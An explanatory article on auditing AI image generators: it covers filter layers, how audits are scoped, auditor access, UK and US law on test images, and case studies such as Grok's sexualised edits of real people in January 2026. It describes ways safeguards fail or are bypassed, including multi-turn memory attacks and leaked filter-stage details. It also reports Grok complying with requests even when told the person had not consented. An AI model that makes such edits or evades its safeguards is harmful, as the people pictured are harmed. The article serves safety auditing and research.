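# Security audits of AI image generators: how they are done and what they show

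## How image generators are guarded and what it means to audit them

An AI image generator makes pictures from written descriptions. Many current products also edit photographs that users upload, and some work inside a chat assistant, where a user can develop a picture over a whole conversation. The companies that run these generators set rules on what they may produce. The most familiar rule prohibits sexual images of real people, and others cover gore, extremism, self-harm and political deception. A security audit tests whether someone can make a deployed system break such a rule or reveal information it should protect.

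An audit tests a system of several programs, one of which is the image model. Any part meant to prevent prohibited output is a safeguard. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) points out that commercial developers do not publish their exact designs, so researchers work from a general layout. *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) presents a layout with filters at four points: on the user's request (the prompt), after an optional rewriting step, on the encoded text, and on the finished image.

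### The path of a request

For example, an image generator might have a harmless rule, "no images of named politicians", and a user might ask it for a picture of a serving prime minister eating ice cream.

The company can check an account before its user sends a prompt. OpenAI requires identity verification, among other conditions, for access to some of its products and models. Singh, writing in the newspaper Business Standard, described the check for organisations: it takes a government-issued ID, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. The check has also applied to image generation. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Gpt-images-1 403*, reproduces the error message shown to unverified organisations that tried to use GPT Image 1, a model since shut down. Verification identifies the account holder but doesn't show what they will ask for. When requests come through another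 firm's app, the account belongs to that firm. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide recommends, but does not require, that the app send a scrambled identifier for each end user.

Next, the prompt filter checks the request before any image is generated. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lists the usual kinds: blocklists of forbidden words, classifiers trained on labelled text, and language models that assess the request as a whole. Such filters are cheap to run, which helps to explain why they are common. A blocklist catches the prime minister's name only if someone has added it, so it misses a newly appointed minister until the list is updated. It also blocks an innocent request about a baker who shares the prime minister's name. A language model should handle both cases better because it can use context. Prompt filters can't check the image itself, though, and the same prompt can produce a harmless image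 on one run and a violation on the next.

Some systems then pass the request to a prompt rewriter, a language model that expands it into a fuller description. OpenAI's *Images* reference for developers includes a field for the resulting "revised prompt". The rewriter can refuse the request. It can also enforce the system's rule without telling the user, by dropping the prohibited part and passing on a description of, say, an anonymous man in a suit. Villa and colleagues note that identical prompts can get different results because language models vary from run to run. An auditor who tries each prompt only once may therefore mistake a chance result for a reliable safeguard. The order of the parts also matters, because a filter placed before the rewriter never checks the text that the image model receives.

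The text encoder turns the final wording into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A filter here can measure how close a request is to a forbidden idea, whatever words the user chose. Someone still has to set the threshold, and a request for a prime minister with an ice cream is close to many innocent ones. *InGuard* (2026) places its safeguards inside the model. One component grades the embedding, another alters the embeddings of risky prompts, and a third inspects an estimate of the picture partway through generation. On five models it reached safety rates of 97.9 to 98.8 per cent, at least as good as a guardrail fitted outside the model, and it cut the disturbance to harmless requests by 57.5 to 73.5 per cent.

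Developers can also work on the image model itself. They can try to erase a concept by retraining the model or steering the generation process, or they can train the model to answer a hostile request with a safe picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a safety document released with the product, gives figures for a model trained to respond safely. On the same hostile prompts, 22.0 per cent of images from the standard mode contained a violation, compared with 6.7 per cent from the "thinking" mode, which reasons before it draws and has had this training. Both figures are from before any images were filtered out.

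The last safeguard is the output filter, which checks the finished image before it reaches the user. According to *Mirage* (2026), some output filters use CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same numerical space, to measure how close the image is to a list of forbidden concepts. An output filter receives only the image unless its designers also give it the prompt. It can catch a violation that came from an innocent-looking prompt, but it needs some way of recognising faces to identify the prime minister, and it may not distinguish the prime minister from a lookalike.

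OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0 show how much a second layer adds. An automated grader judged 685 of the standard mode's 3,112 test images to be violations. The prompt layer alone would have caught 529 of these (77.2 per cent), the image layer alone 598 (87.3 per cent), and the two together 658 (96.1 per cent). If the two layers' misses were unrelated, about 20 images would have got past both, but 27 did. The difference is small and rests on few images, but it suggests, as one would expect, that images that are hard for one layer to catch are somewhat more likely to be hard for the other. An auditor should therefore not estimate the combined miss rate by multiplying the two separate rates.

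The mix of safeguards also differs from rule to rule. In tests of the Sunburst model reported in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, 1.09 per cent of hostile prompts ended with a prohibited image that the safeguards would have let through. For hate, 87.7 per cent of the prompts produced a harmless picture and the safeguards blocked most of the rest. For sexual content only 10.4 per cent produced a harmless picture, and blocking accounted for 89.1 per cent. The rule on sexual images thus hangs almost wholly on the filters, and a fault in them would do far more damage there than the overall figure suggests. (The company has since brought out Images 2.6, with a system card of its own|.)

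Some monitoring happens after the user has received the image. OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for biological misuse, and sometimes suspends accounts that show a continuing pattern of it. Reviewers who can compare many requests may spot a campaign that checks on single requests would miss, but they cannot take back images already delivered and may mistake an auditor for an attacker.

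### Photographs, conversations and connected accounts

The path above covers requests made entirely in one typed sentence. When a user edits an uploaded photograph, the photograph can identify the prime minister while the instruction names nobody, and a filter that reads only text would miss this. A system that accepts uploads therefore needs to check both the picture itself and the combination of picture and words, since each may be harmless alone. OpenAI lists both checks among the safeguards of Images 2.5.

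Chat memory lets a user build up a request over several messages, asking for a picture and then for changes, so the last message may mean little without the earlier ones. *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025) tested whether this helps an attacker, using a purpose-built imitation of a commercial system with memory and two stages of filtering. Its multi-turn attack beat the best earlier method by a 20 per cent margin in attack success rate. This rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and it depends heavily on how the tester defines an attempt and a success. The attack also worked on real commercial platforms.

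Connected accounts add material that the user never typed or uploaded. Sharon (2026) announced in *The Gemini app is bringing personalized image creation to more users* that eligible Americans who opt in can let Gemini draw on Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search when it makes pictures. A four-word request may now include a family photograph. Unless the company also checks the retrieved material, its prompt filter examines only a small part of the input.

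### Models without the outer layers

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run and alter. One example is Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, a German model with 32 billion parameters that generates, edits and combines images. Account checks, prompt filters and output filters are separate programs on a company's servers, so someone who runs the model on their own machine decides which of them to use, if any. A concept erased during training stays erased in the downloaded model, at least until someone retrains it.

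For a downloaded model, the remaining safeguard is the licence. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-klein-9B / LICENSE.md* requires users either to maintain content filters or to review the model's output for unlawful material before passing it on. The company has grounds to act against a user who ignores these terms, but the licence does not stop the program from running. For the company's own hosted service, Black Forest Labs' *Responsible AI Development Policy* promises filters on prompts, uploads and outputs "when law requires". An audit of the hosted service therefore tests a different system from an audit of the downloaded file, even when the image model is identical.

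### Audit, red-teaming and benchmark

Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary who tries to make it fail. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to Prussian war games of the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The practice spread to Cold War simulations and computer security before it reached AI, where, according to the paper, testers still don't agree on its scope, structure or criteria. The paper also argues that most AI red teams test models and neglect the systems around them. That objection has some force for image generators, because much of their safety depends on filters.

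A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a fixed way of scoring the results, so the same test can be run on different systems or versions. An audit is a planned test of a system against a stated rule, with a recorded method and a reported result. It may use a benchmark, a red team or both.

Benchmarks, red teams and audits would test the rule about politicians differently. For a benchmark, a tester might put 500 politicians' names into one standard sentence and send the requests to every generator on the market. The scores would show which products handle plain requests better, but would reveal little about what a determined person could obtain. A red team would spend a week trying whatever its members could think of. One convincing picture would prove that the rule can fail, but not show how often it does. An auditor first has to decide what the rule covers, such as whether it includes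 caricatures, candidates who lost, or politicians who appear in an uploaded photograph but aren't named in the request. The auditor puts these decisions in writing, specifies the product, version and type of account, records every request, including the refused ones, and reports the failures as a share of that total.

OpenAI (2025) built an automated test of GPT-4o's image generator from thousands of conversations in which hired red-teamers had attacked the system. With filters on prompts and outputs alone, the system avoided prohibited output in 95.5 per cent of cases. Allowing the chat model to refuse requests as well raised this to 97.1 per cent. It also raised the share of legitimate requests that the system turned down from 5.9 to 14.4 per cent, which an audit that counted only violations would have missed.

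### Two kinds of failure

The obvious failure is that the system produces an image its rules forbid. The other is that it leaks information, such as the rewriter's hidden instructions, how the filters work, pictures from the training data or a user's private files. Villa and colleagues found a leak of this kind while reconstructing the safeguards of OpenAI's DALL·E models, which the company retired in May 2026. ChatGPT was sending users' browsers the rewritten prompt and the stage at which the system had rejected a request, though it displayed neither on screen. The researchers reported the flaw, and OpenAI's security team acknowledged it.

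Whether such information counts as a leak depends on what the developer means to keep secret. According to OpenAI's current guide, an error message may show developers whether the block came at the input or the output stage, along with a broad category such as violence, but the classifiers' internal labels and scores stay hidden. Such leaks matter partly because an attacker who knows which safeguard stopped a request can target it next, which makes the other kind of failure more likely.

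### Who audits, and what they can see

Most outsiders have black-box access, meaning they can send and receive only what an ordinary user can. On some systems, they see only the final decision to accept or reject.

Developers can see more of their own systems than outside testers can. Only someone inside OpenAI could have run two layers separately over the same 685 images. But developers also want to release the product, and they choose which results to publish. Testers hired by a developer may get deeper access under contract, but the developer is their client. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), for example, is the company's own announcement of favourable third-party evaluations of its FLUX.2 models. Security firms that test uninvited have the opposite incentive, since a striking failure is good advertising. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass*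 (2026) describes a way around ChatGPT's safeguards that the firm discovered on 1 January, disclosed to OpenAI on 28 January and published on 19 February.

Academics usually have black-box access to commercial products and complete access to open-weight models. Journals and conferences reward new attacks more readily than reports that found no weaknesses, but patient testing is still useful. In *Open Models, Open Risks*, Han and five co-authors (2026) identified open models that seemed benign and showed unsafe behaviour only under systematic evaluation. They reported high-risk cases to Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and run them as small apps.

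Campaign groups look for harm that supports a demand for change, which shapes what they test but doesn't necessarily make their evidence unreliable. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the non-profit AI Forensics sent one plain request, with no adversarial technique, to nine leading image-editing models on Hugging Face. Seven returned an undressed version of the person in the photograph. The result is easy to check because the test was so simple, but it doesn't show how the other two models would have responded to a more determined attacker.

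Journalists test generators as ordinary users do, and may also have inside sources. They need a story, and a generator that follows its rules is seldom newsworthy. Their reports can prompt people with more authority to act. Two days after WIRED reported on deepfake nudes at Hugging Face in July 2026, the company was asked, in a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), what review and approval an image-editing app had to pass before it became public. Prompting the app would not answer that question. Regulators may have the legal power to demand such records, and they examine whether a company broke the law, which is a different standard from the company's own rules.

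## Setting the scope of an audit within the law

The scope of an audit is a written plan of what the auditors will test, how, and for how long. The results apply only to what was tested, so a test of a system's phone app in English does not show how the system behaves outside the app or in other languages. The scope also has to keep the auditors within the law, because some of the images that generators should refuse to make are illegal to create, even in a test.

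Every scope needs a threat model, which is a statement of who the assumed attacker is, what they want and what they can do. A bored user with ten minutes and a blackmailer with several accounts may want the same picture, but safeguards that stop the bored user may not stop the blackmailer.

### Choosing what to test

An auditor starts from the written rule. Companies tend to publish broad rules, but an audit needs one specific enough for two judges to agree on whether a given picture breaks it. For example, it is unclear whether a rule against sexual images of real people covers a painted nude with a recognisable face, or a photo in which the AI has replaced someone's coat with a swimsuit. An auditor who counts only full nudity will miss the swimsuit edits and report fewer violations, though the people pictured may object to them just as strongly. The company's rule can also differ from the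 law, so the scope should state which of the two the audit tests.

Auditors should next specify which product and version they will test. One image model may serve a phone app, a chat assistant and other firms' websites, each with its own filters, so a good result for one is weak evidence about the rest. Results also go out of date. OpenAI released Images 2.0, 2.5 and 2.6 within 2026, and a company can change a filter overnight without renaming the product. Auditors should therefore record the time of every request as well as the version number. Repeating some early requests at the end can help show whether the system changed during the audit.

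Many products offer both an app and a programming interface (API). Testers like the API because a script can send it thousands of requests overnight. But the app may have safeguards that the API lacks, such as the chat-model refusals that improved GPT-4o's results in OpenAI's test. Testing only the API could therefore exaggerate the risk from people using the app, while testing only the app could miss weaker safeguards in the API, which anyone with a developer account can use.

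Some APIs let developers choose how strict the filters are. OpenAI's image API has offered a standard moderation setting and a less restrictive one called "low". If an audit covers only the standard setting, its results don't apply to apps that use the low one, and users of those apps may not know which setting is in use.

Testing only in English also misses weaknesses in how filters handle other languages. A blocklist works only in the languages of its entries, and a classifier works best in the languages of its training examples, while the image model may respond to prompts in many more. Each extra language needs a fluent speaker to write or check the requests, because a poor machine translation can turn a hostile request into a harmless one, and the auditor would then wrongly conclude that the filter had worked.

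Audits that use only typed requests leave out photo editing. If the scope includes uploads, the auditor has to decide whose photographs to use. Pictures of celebrities test whether the system recognises famous faces, but this doesn't help private people, who aren't on any filter's list. Computer-generated faces avoid the problem of consent, but they may not show how the editor handles a badly lit snapshot of a real person.

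The attacker's skill and budget greatly affect the result. AI Forensics, which sent each model a single plain request, assumed almost no skill. Budget matters because image generators can respond differently to the same request. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of producing a violation, someone who tries 200 times has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). An audit that allows one attempt per prompt measures only the risk from someone who tries once.

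Finally, auditors should write down a rule for when to stop before they begin. Stopping at the first violation is enough to prove that a safeguard can fail, but it distorts the failure rate. Suppose a system fails on 2 per cent of requests. If many auditors each stopped at their first violation and divided one by the number of requests they had sent, their results would average about 8 per cent, because those who found a violation early would report very high rates. If testers instead stop when they run out of ideas, a clean result may reflect their patience more than the system's safety. Sending a fixed number of requests, regardless of the results, avoids both problems.

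### How much the auditor can see

With black-box access, an auditor sees what an ordinary user would get. A company can also share its logs, let the auditor run its filters separately, or provide the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

| Access | What an auditor can find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Whether an ordinary user can obtain a violation | Which safeguard stopped a request, and how narrowly |
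| Logs | What each safeguard decided, and how the rewriter changed the prompt | How the safeguards would treat requests that nobody has sent |
| Filters run separately | Which prompts or images each filter misses | How often the image model produces such images |
| Weights | What the model can draw with no filters, and whether retraining restores an erased ability | How the company's complete service behaves |

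OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0 show what a black-box audit can miss. A black-box auditor running the same test would have found only the 27 violations that got past both layers, about 0.9 per cent of the images. The auditor would not have learned that 156 violations, nearly six times as many, would have got through if the layer that checks finished images had failed.

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need deeper access than the ability to send requests to a model and see its outputs. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of all possible requests, so a black-box test supports weak conclusions about the rest. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, instead of searching by trial and error. The auditor can also retrain the model briefly to find out whether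 a dangerous ability is missing or merely suppressed. Black-box access makes it hard to test a system's parts separately, and so to find the cause of a failure. The paper also recommends "outside-the-box" access to materials such as training data, documentation and the company's own test results, which help an auditor decide where to look.

How much access an audit needs depends on the claim it has to support. AI Forensics needed only black-box access to show that editing models would undress people. Supporting a claim that a system is safe takes much more, and the argument of Casper and colleagues is strongest for audits of that kind. For image generators, though, logs and separate access to the filters around the model would often reveal more than the weights, at less risk to the company. An auditor who has only the weights can't examine those filters.

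Developers have reasons to restrict access. Weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, so a leak would give the product to competitors and to people who want to use it without filters. Logs contain customers' requests and photographs. An auditor who learns a filter's threshold would know how to stay just below it. Casper and colleagues reply that a company can let auditors work through a restricted interface or on its own premises, and can bind them by contract. These measures remove much of the risk of theft, but they cost money, and unless the law requires access, the company still chooses which auditors get it.

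The debate has since moved towards matching an auditor's access to the claim being tested. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any auditor, partly because it protects trade secrets and is easy to standardise. It also proposes a way to decide how much more access to grant. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) supports deeper access. Its experiments showed that language models trained to forget dangerous knowledge could recover it after as few as 16 steps of further training. Testers with only black-box access could not have run those experiments. The same test suits image models with "erased" concepts, particularly those anyone can download.

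### Permission from the company

Terms of service commonly prohibit users from bypassing safeguards, which is what an auditor tries to do. The most likely penalty is a closed account, which can end an audit halfway through. If the company verifies identities, the auditor may not be able to open another account for some time.

Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts for testing. A promise or law of this kind is called a safe harbour. It can also make audits more thorough, because a researcher who expects a ban has a reason to stop early or avoid the most revealing requests. But a company's promise binds only that company. An auditor who reaches a model through another firm's app needs permission from both firms, and neither can prevent a criminal prosecution.

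In 2022, the US Department of Justice adopted a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law. The policy guides federal prosecutors but doesn't prevent a company from suing. It was also written with security flaws in mind, so a search for prohibited pictures may not qualify. In 2024, the US Copyright Office considered whether to exempt research on generative AI from the law against breaking digital locks. It recommended against an exemption because it found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

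### Images that are illegal to make

An auditor who has the company's permission can still break the law if the images generated are themselves illegal. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet confirms that British law already prohibits creating, possessing or distributing sexual images of children, including those made with AI. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the law either blocks companies from testing whether their own models can produce such images or exposes them to significant legal risk. Developers therefore can't identify when their safeguards fail or verify that a fix has worked. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a record of proceedings in the House of Lords, the government acknowledged that public safety organisations face the same risk.

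Ministers announced a remedy in November 2025, a "technology testing defence" for testers authorised by the government. The UK government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* gave AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which works to remove abuse images from the internet, as examples of possible testers. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it expects the government to authorise only "a small number of organisations". The law does not rule out applications from university researchers and security firms, but nobody has promised to authorise them.

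Besides images of children, the planned defence covers extreme pornography and intimate images of people who have not consented, according to *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025).

The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but it did not itself protect any tester. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lets the Secretary of State create defences through regulations. That power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but ministers do not appear to have made any regulations by early December. An organisation can't rely on the testing defence until ministers have made regulations and authorised that organisation. Until then, deliberately producing these images in an audit carries the same legal risk as it did before the announcement.

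The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it and make a breach of the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Parliament has to approve the regulations, but ministers can then authorise individual testers without a vote. The UK government argues that this will let it update authorisations promptly and avoid gaps in testing. Parliament therefore won't vote on whether the chosen testers are independent of the companies whose models they test.

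The scheme would permit testing without requiring it. When it was announced, the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to do more. A technology minister, asked about making tests a legal requirement, ruled nothing out but made no commitment in the written parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026).

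Audits of photo editors must also comply with the law on intimate images of adults. Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026) explains that since 6 February 2026 it has been an offence in the UK to create an intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to request one. A tester who asks an editor to undress a stranger in a photograph may therefore commit a crime, even if the editor refuses. The safest course is to use photographs of adults who have agreed in writing to this specific use.

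Keeping the results can also be an offence. PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes new offences that took effect on 6 November 2026. They cover possessing pornographic images of strangulation or suffocation, of sex between relatives, and of sexual activity involving someone who is, or pretends to be, under 16. AI-made images count if a reasonable person would think they showed real people. An accused person can avoid conviction by proving a legitimate reason for having the image, which an auditor might be able to do. The Act lists the strangulation and suffocation offence among those the testing defence can cover, but not the other two, which ministers have the power to add.

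The Act also affects auditors of open-weight models, because it creates an offence of possessing a program made or adapted to produce sexual images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years. This offence was not yet in force in August 2026. Once it is, someone who downloads a suspicious model to examine it could be at legal risk even before generating any images. The Act provides a defence for anyone who can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and the testing regulations could also protect authorised organisations.

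As of 2025, American federal law had no equivalent of the British testing scheme. Possessing a computer-generated sexual image indistinguishable from one of a real child was a crime, and the statute made no exception for testing. It offered a defence to people with fewer than three such images who promptly destroyed them or reported them to the authorities. That might protect a tester who produced such an image by accident, but testers can't base a planned series of tests on it. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects some wholly invented images. Testers can't safely rely on that decision either, because it doesn't protect obscene images or altered pictures of identifiable children, and no one can know exactly what a generator will produce before running it.

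For images of adults, the main US federal statute, the Take It Down Act of 2025, is narrower than the British law. It criminalizes publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, but not making them in private. State laws may go further, so an audit with testers in several states needs legal advice for each state.

### Testing without making the images

Developers who can't run the test itself have had to use what AISI calls "indirect and imperfect methods". Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, for example, commits the company to stress-testing its models for this ability throughout development, but only "within the bounds of law". No standard test set exists, because so few people may lawfully hold the material it would need.

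One method is to test component abilities separately. The tester checks whether a model can make sexual images of adults and whether it can draw children in ordinary scenes. A model that lacks either ability is less likely to produce abuse images. A model with both might be able to combine them, but the tests can't establish whether it would, or whether the filters would catch the result. They also can't show whether a model produces abuse images only when someone explicitly asks or sometimes does so without an explicit request, a distinction the American child-safety organisation Thorn made in comments to the US standards agency, NIST. Models that produce them without an explicit request also endanger innocent users and testers.

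Developers can also check the training data. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched LAION-5B, a public collection of links to several billion images, partly by comparing digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images. The search found more than 3,000 suspected cases, many of which outside organisations confirmed. Developers can use such checks to remove illegal material and spare victims further use of their images. But fingerprints identify only images already catalogued, and a model trained on clean data may still produce abuse images by combining what it has learned from lawful ones. Someone can also retrain an open-weight model on illegal images later. Partly for this reason, AISI warns that checks on a base model before release cannot fully prevent misuse, even with stronger legal powers to test.

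Developers can test some filters without generating any images. A developer can disconnect the image model and send hostile prompts to the prompt filter, which measures how much the filter catches but not what the model would have drawn from the requests that got past it. For the output filter, an organisation with legal authority to hold abuse images could run the developer's filter on them and return only the scores. This would test the filter directly on real material, but archived images may differ from what a new generator produces, and a filter can do well on one and badly on the other.

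Auditors can also test a lawful category, such as adult nudity, and use the result as a guide to an unlawful one, such as sexual images of children. The result is weak evidence because companies enforce different rules by different means, as OpenAI's Sunburst results for hate and sexual content showed, and a company may use separate filters for images of children.

Thorn (2025) and the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint safety protocol for developers and companies that host models on 17 December 2025. AISI describes it as guidance on acting on test results and on managing risks outside formal testing. It also lists detecting abuse images in training data and in models' output among the unsolved technical problems. Two of the substitutes described above therefore depend on unreliable tools.

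### Protecting the testers

Even a lawful audit can require people to look at hundreds of violent or sexual images. AISI says the conditions for authorised testing in Britain should cover researchers' wellbeing, among other matters. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse and colleagues (2025) argue that red-teamers face an additional strain because they have to play the attacker. Unlike content moderators, who review what other people have made, red-teamers think up hostile requests, send them and then see the results. The paper looks for remedies in occupations with similar demands, including acting and conflict photography.

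Much of the protection for testers comes from ordinary working arrangements. Software can sort and blur the images first, so that a person opens only the doubtful ones at full size. The team can limit the hours anyone spends on the worst categories and let people move to other work without giving a reason. Managers should settle these arrangements before testing starts, since a tester who has to ask for relief may worry about seeming unfit for the job. Blurring can make judgments less accurate because it can hide the detail that decides whether an image breaks the rule. Teams usually compromise by unblurring an image briefly when the judges disagree, and accept that the audit will take longer.

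The team also needs a plan in case the generator produces an illegal image that nobody asked for. Auditors normally save everything as evidence, but saving or forwarding a sexual image of a child can be a further offence. A lawyer should therefore write a procedure in advance, covering who stops the test, who decides on deletion and who contacts the authorities.

### A worked example

Larkfield, an imaginary British company, sells a photo editor called Tidy and has invited an outside firm to audit it. A one-page scope might read as follows.

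| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Question | How often does Tidy turn an ordinary photograph of a real adult into a nude or sexual image? |
| Rule | Larkfield prohibits "nude or sexual edits of real people". An edit breaks the rule if it makes the person nude, puts them in a sexual pose, or dresses them in underwear or swimwear that the original does not show. |
| Assumed attacker | Someone with an acquaintance's photograph, a paid account, no technical training and up to five days to spend. |
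| Product | Tidy 4.1, using British accounts, from 11 to 29 January 2027. |
| Photographs | Twelve volunteers, all over 30 and clearly adult in appearance. Each consents in writing to the kinds of edit that the audit will request, and can withdraw at any time. |
| Main test | Through the API on the standard moderation setting: 12 photographs × 20 instructions × 3 languages (English, Polish and Urdu) × 3 repeats = 2,160 requests. |
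| Comparison tests | The 240 English combinations once through the app and once on the API's low moderation setting, plus 240 harmless edits to count wrongful refusals. On the last day, testers repeat 50 requests from the first day. |
| Free testing | Two testers work for five days each and may send up to 1,500 requests each, in conversations of any length. The auditors report these results separately, because the testers choose each request in the light of the last. |
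| Access | Larkfield supplies logs of every safeguard's decision and lets the auditors run the output filter separately. It does not supply the weights. |
| Permission | Larkfield agrees in writing not to sue the auditors or close their accounts for work within this scope. A lawyer reviews the instructions before testing starts. |
| Exclusions | No photographs of children, no requests for sexual images of anyone under 18 or pretending to be, and no requests for extreme pornography or for the other pornographic images that British law prohibits people from possessing. |
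| Stopping rule | Testers complete the main and comparison tests however many violations they find. They stop at once if an image appears to sexualise a child or to contain another customer's photograph. Nobody copies or forwards the image, and the lawyer's written procedure applies. |
| Testers' welfare | Software blurs every result. Nobody reviews images for more than two hours a day, and anyone can leave the project without giving a reason. A counsellor is available throughout. |
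| Records | The auditors store images in encrypted form and delete them 90 days after the final report. They keep the text records. |
| Not tested | Other languages, group photographs, attackers who use automated tools, and any version of Tidy released after 4.1. |

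## Plain requests and hand-written attacks

An audit usually starts with a direct request, in which the tester asks in ordinary words for something the rule prohibits. If the system complies, users can get the picture without an attack. If it refuses, it has some safeguard, and the tester can start looking for ways around it. The plain request also gives later results a baseline. An attack that works 70 per cent of the time exposes a serious weakness if plain requests work 5 per cent of the time, but adds nothing if they also work 70 per cent of the time.

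### Photo editors on Hugging Face

In AI Forensics' July 2026 test, seven of nine photo-editing models undressed the person in the picture after a single plain request. The nine models powered the image-editing apps that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant on 25 June. The picture was AI-generated to avoid harming real people.

AI Forensics examined whether apps that use these models have filters that could make them safe to use. It collected up to 100 of the most-liked apps for each of 14 tasks and had a language model review the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3 per cent of these checked their output, and none checked the user's words or photographs. The review covered only code written by each app's author, so it could have missed a filter in an external service that an app calls.

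The group also published image-editing apps and logged what people submitted over one week. Users got an error message instead of a picture. The log held 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A vision-language model sorted them, and the researchers checked some of the results by hand. Of the submissions, 73 per cent were sexual. Among the sexual requests, 83 per cent (about 650) asked the app to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photograph, and 6.7 per cent (about 50) targeted a minor.

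AI Forensics regards 73 per cent as a lower bound for apps of this kind, because nothing about its own apps advertised sexual content. But the figure is probably too high for photo editors in general, because people whose requests ChatGPT refuses have a reason to try a free app on Hugging Face, and someone who got an error may have reworded and resent the request. The log is more useful as a guide to what auditors should test. Recognisable people featured in only 3.6 per cent of requests, so an audit that used only celebrities' photographs would miss most of the demand.

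### Grok in January 2026

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI), has an account on the social network X, where users can publicly ask it for pictures. The Independent reported that X introduced a feature on 29 December 2025 that let users alter photographs of real people, and that many used it to put women in bikinis or sexual poses. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that simple requests were enough to do this, without any attack, and that 95 per cent of the posts that called on Grok were replies to someone else's post.

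Three organisations estimated the scale:

| Who counted | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 images that Grok posted from 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| The New York Times (2026) | More than 4.4 million images posted in nine days | At least 41% probably contained sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group | A random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images made in 11 days | About 65% contained sexualised images of men, women or children |

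The estimates differ partly because the three groups counted different things. A picture of a man in swimming trunks, for example, shows minimal clothing but may not be sexualised. The figures are shares of the images that Grok produced, not failure rates, because a refused request produces no image. A system that refused nine sexual requests out of ten could still have a high share of sexual images if most of its users were asking for them.

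X limited image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January. On 14 January, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), the company said it had also acted to stop "the Grok account" from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing minimal clothing had fallen below 10 per cent by 13–14 January. New filters may explain much of the fall, but the paywall had also changed who was using the tool. Verified users made 22 per cent of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards.

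The company's wording covered Grok's public account, but Grok was also available elsewhere. AI Forensics reported that Grok's own website and app could still produce full nudity and sexual acts. A reporter for The Verge, a technology news site, then uploaded photographs of himself. According to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*, Grok removed his clothes for free in the app, on the website and in the chatbot on X. The test was small, but it showed that the fix did not cover every way of using Grok.

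Reuters ran a larger test, published as *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Six men and three women on its staff, in the US and the UK, gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, but not for full nudity or explicit sex acts. In many requests, they falsely told Grok that the person pictured had not consented or was especially vulnerable. This let them test how Grok responds to a stated lack of consent without using a stranger's photograph.

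The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82 per cent) on 14–16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned it that the person was vulnerable, and in 17 they had told it that the pictures would be used to degrade the person. On 27–28 January it complied with 29 of 43 requests (67 per cent). Reuters could not tell whether the company had changed something or the fall was random. If the requests were independent, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten, so Reuters' doubt is reasonable.

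Only seven of Grok's replies described a request as inappropriate. In other unsuccessful attempts, Grok gave no answer, returned a generic error or drew a different person. Some of these may have been ordinary faults, so counting them all as refusals could overstate how often a safeguard worked. The reporters also sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined. This comparison is the most informative part of the test because it shows that other companies' safeguards could already stop such requests.

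These results describe Grok as it was in January. *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that in October the company introduced measures to stop British users from generating pornographic content with the standalone chatbot. By then Ofcom, the British media regulator, had gathered its evidence on X but had not decided whether the company broke the law.

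### Attacks on the wording

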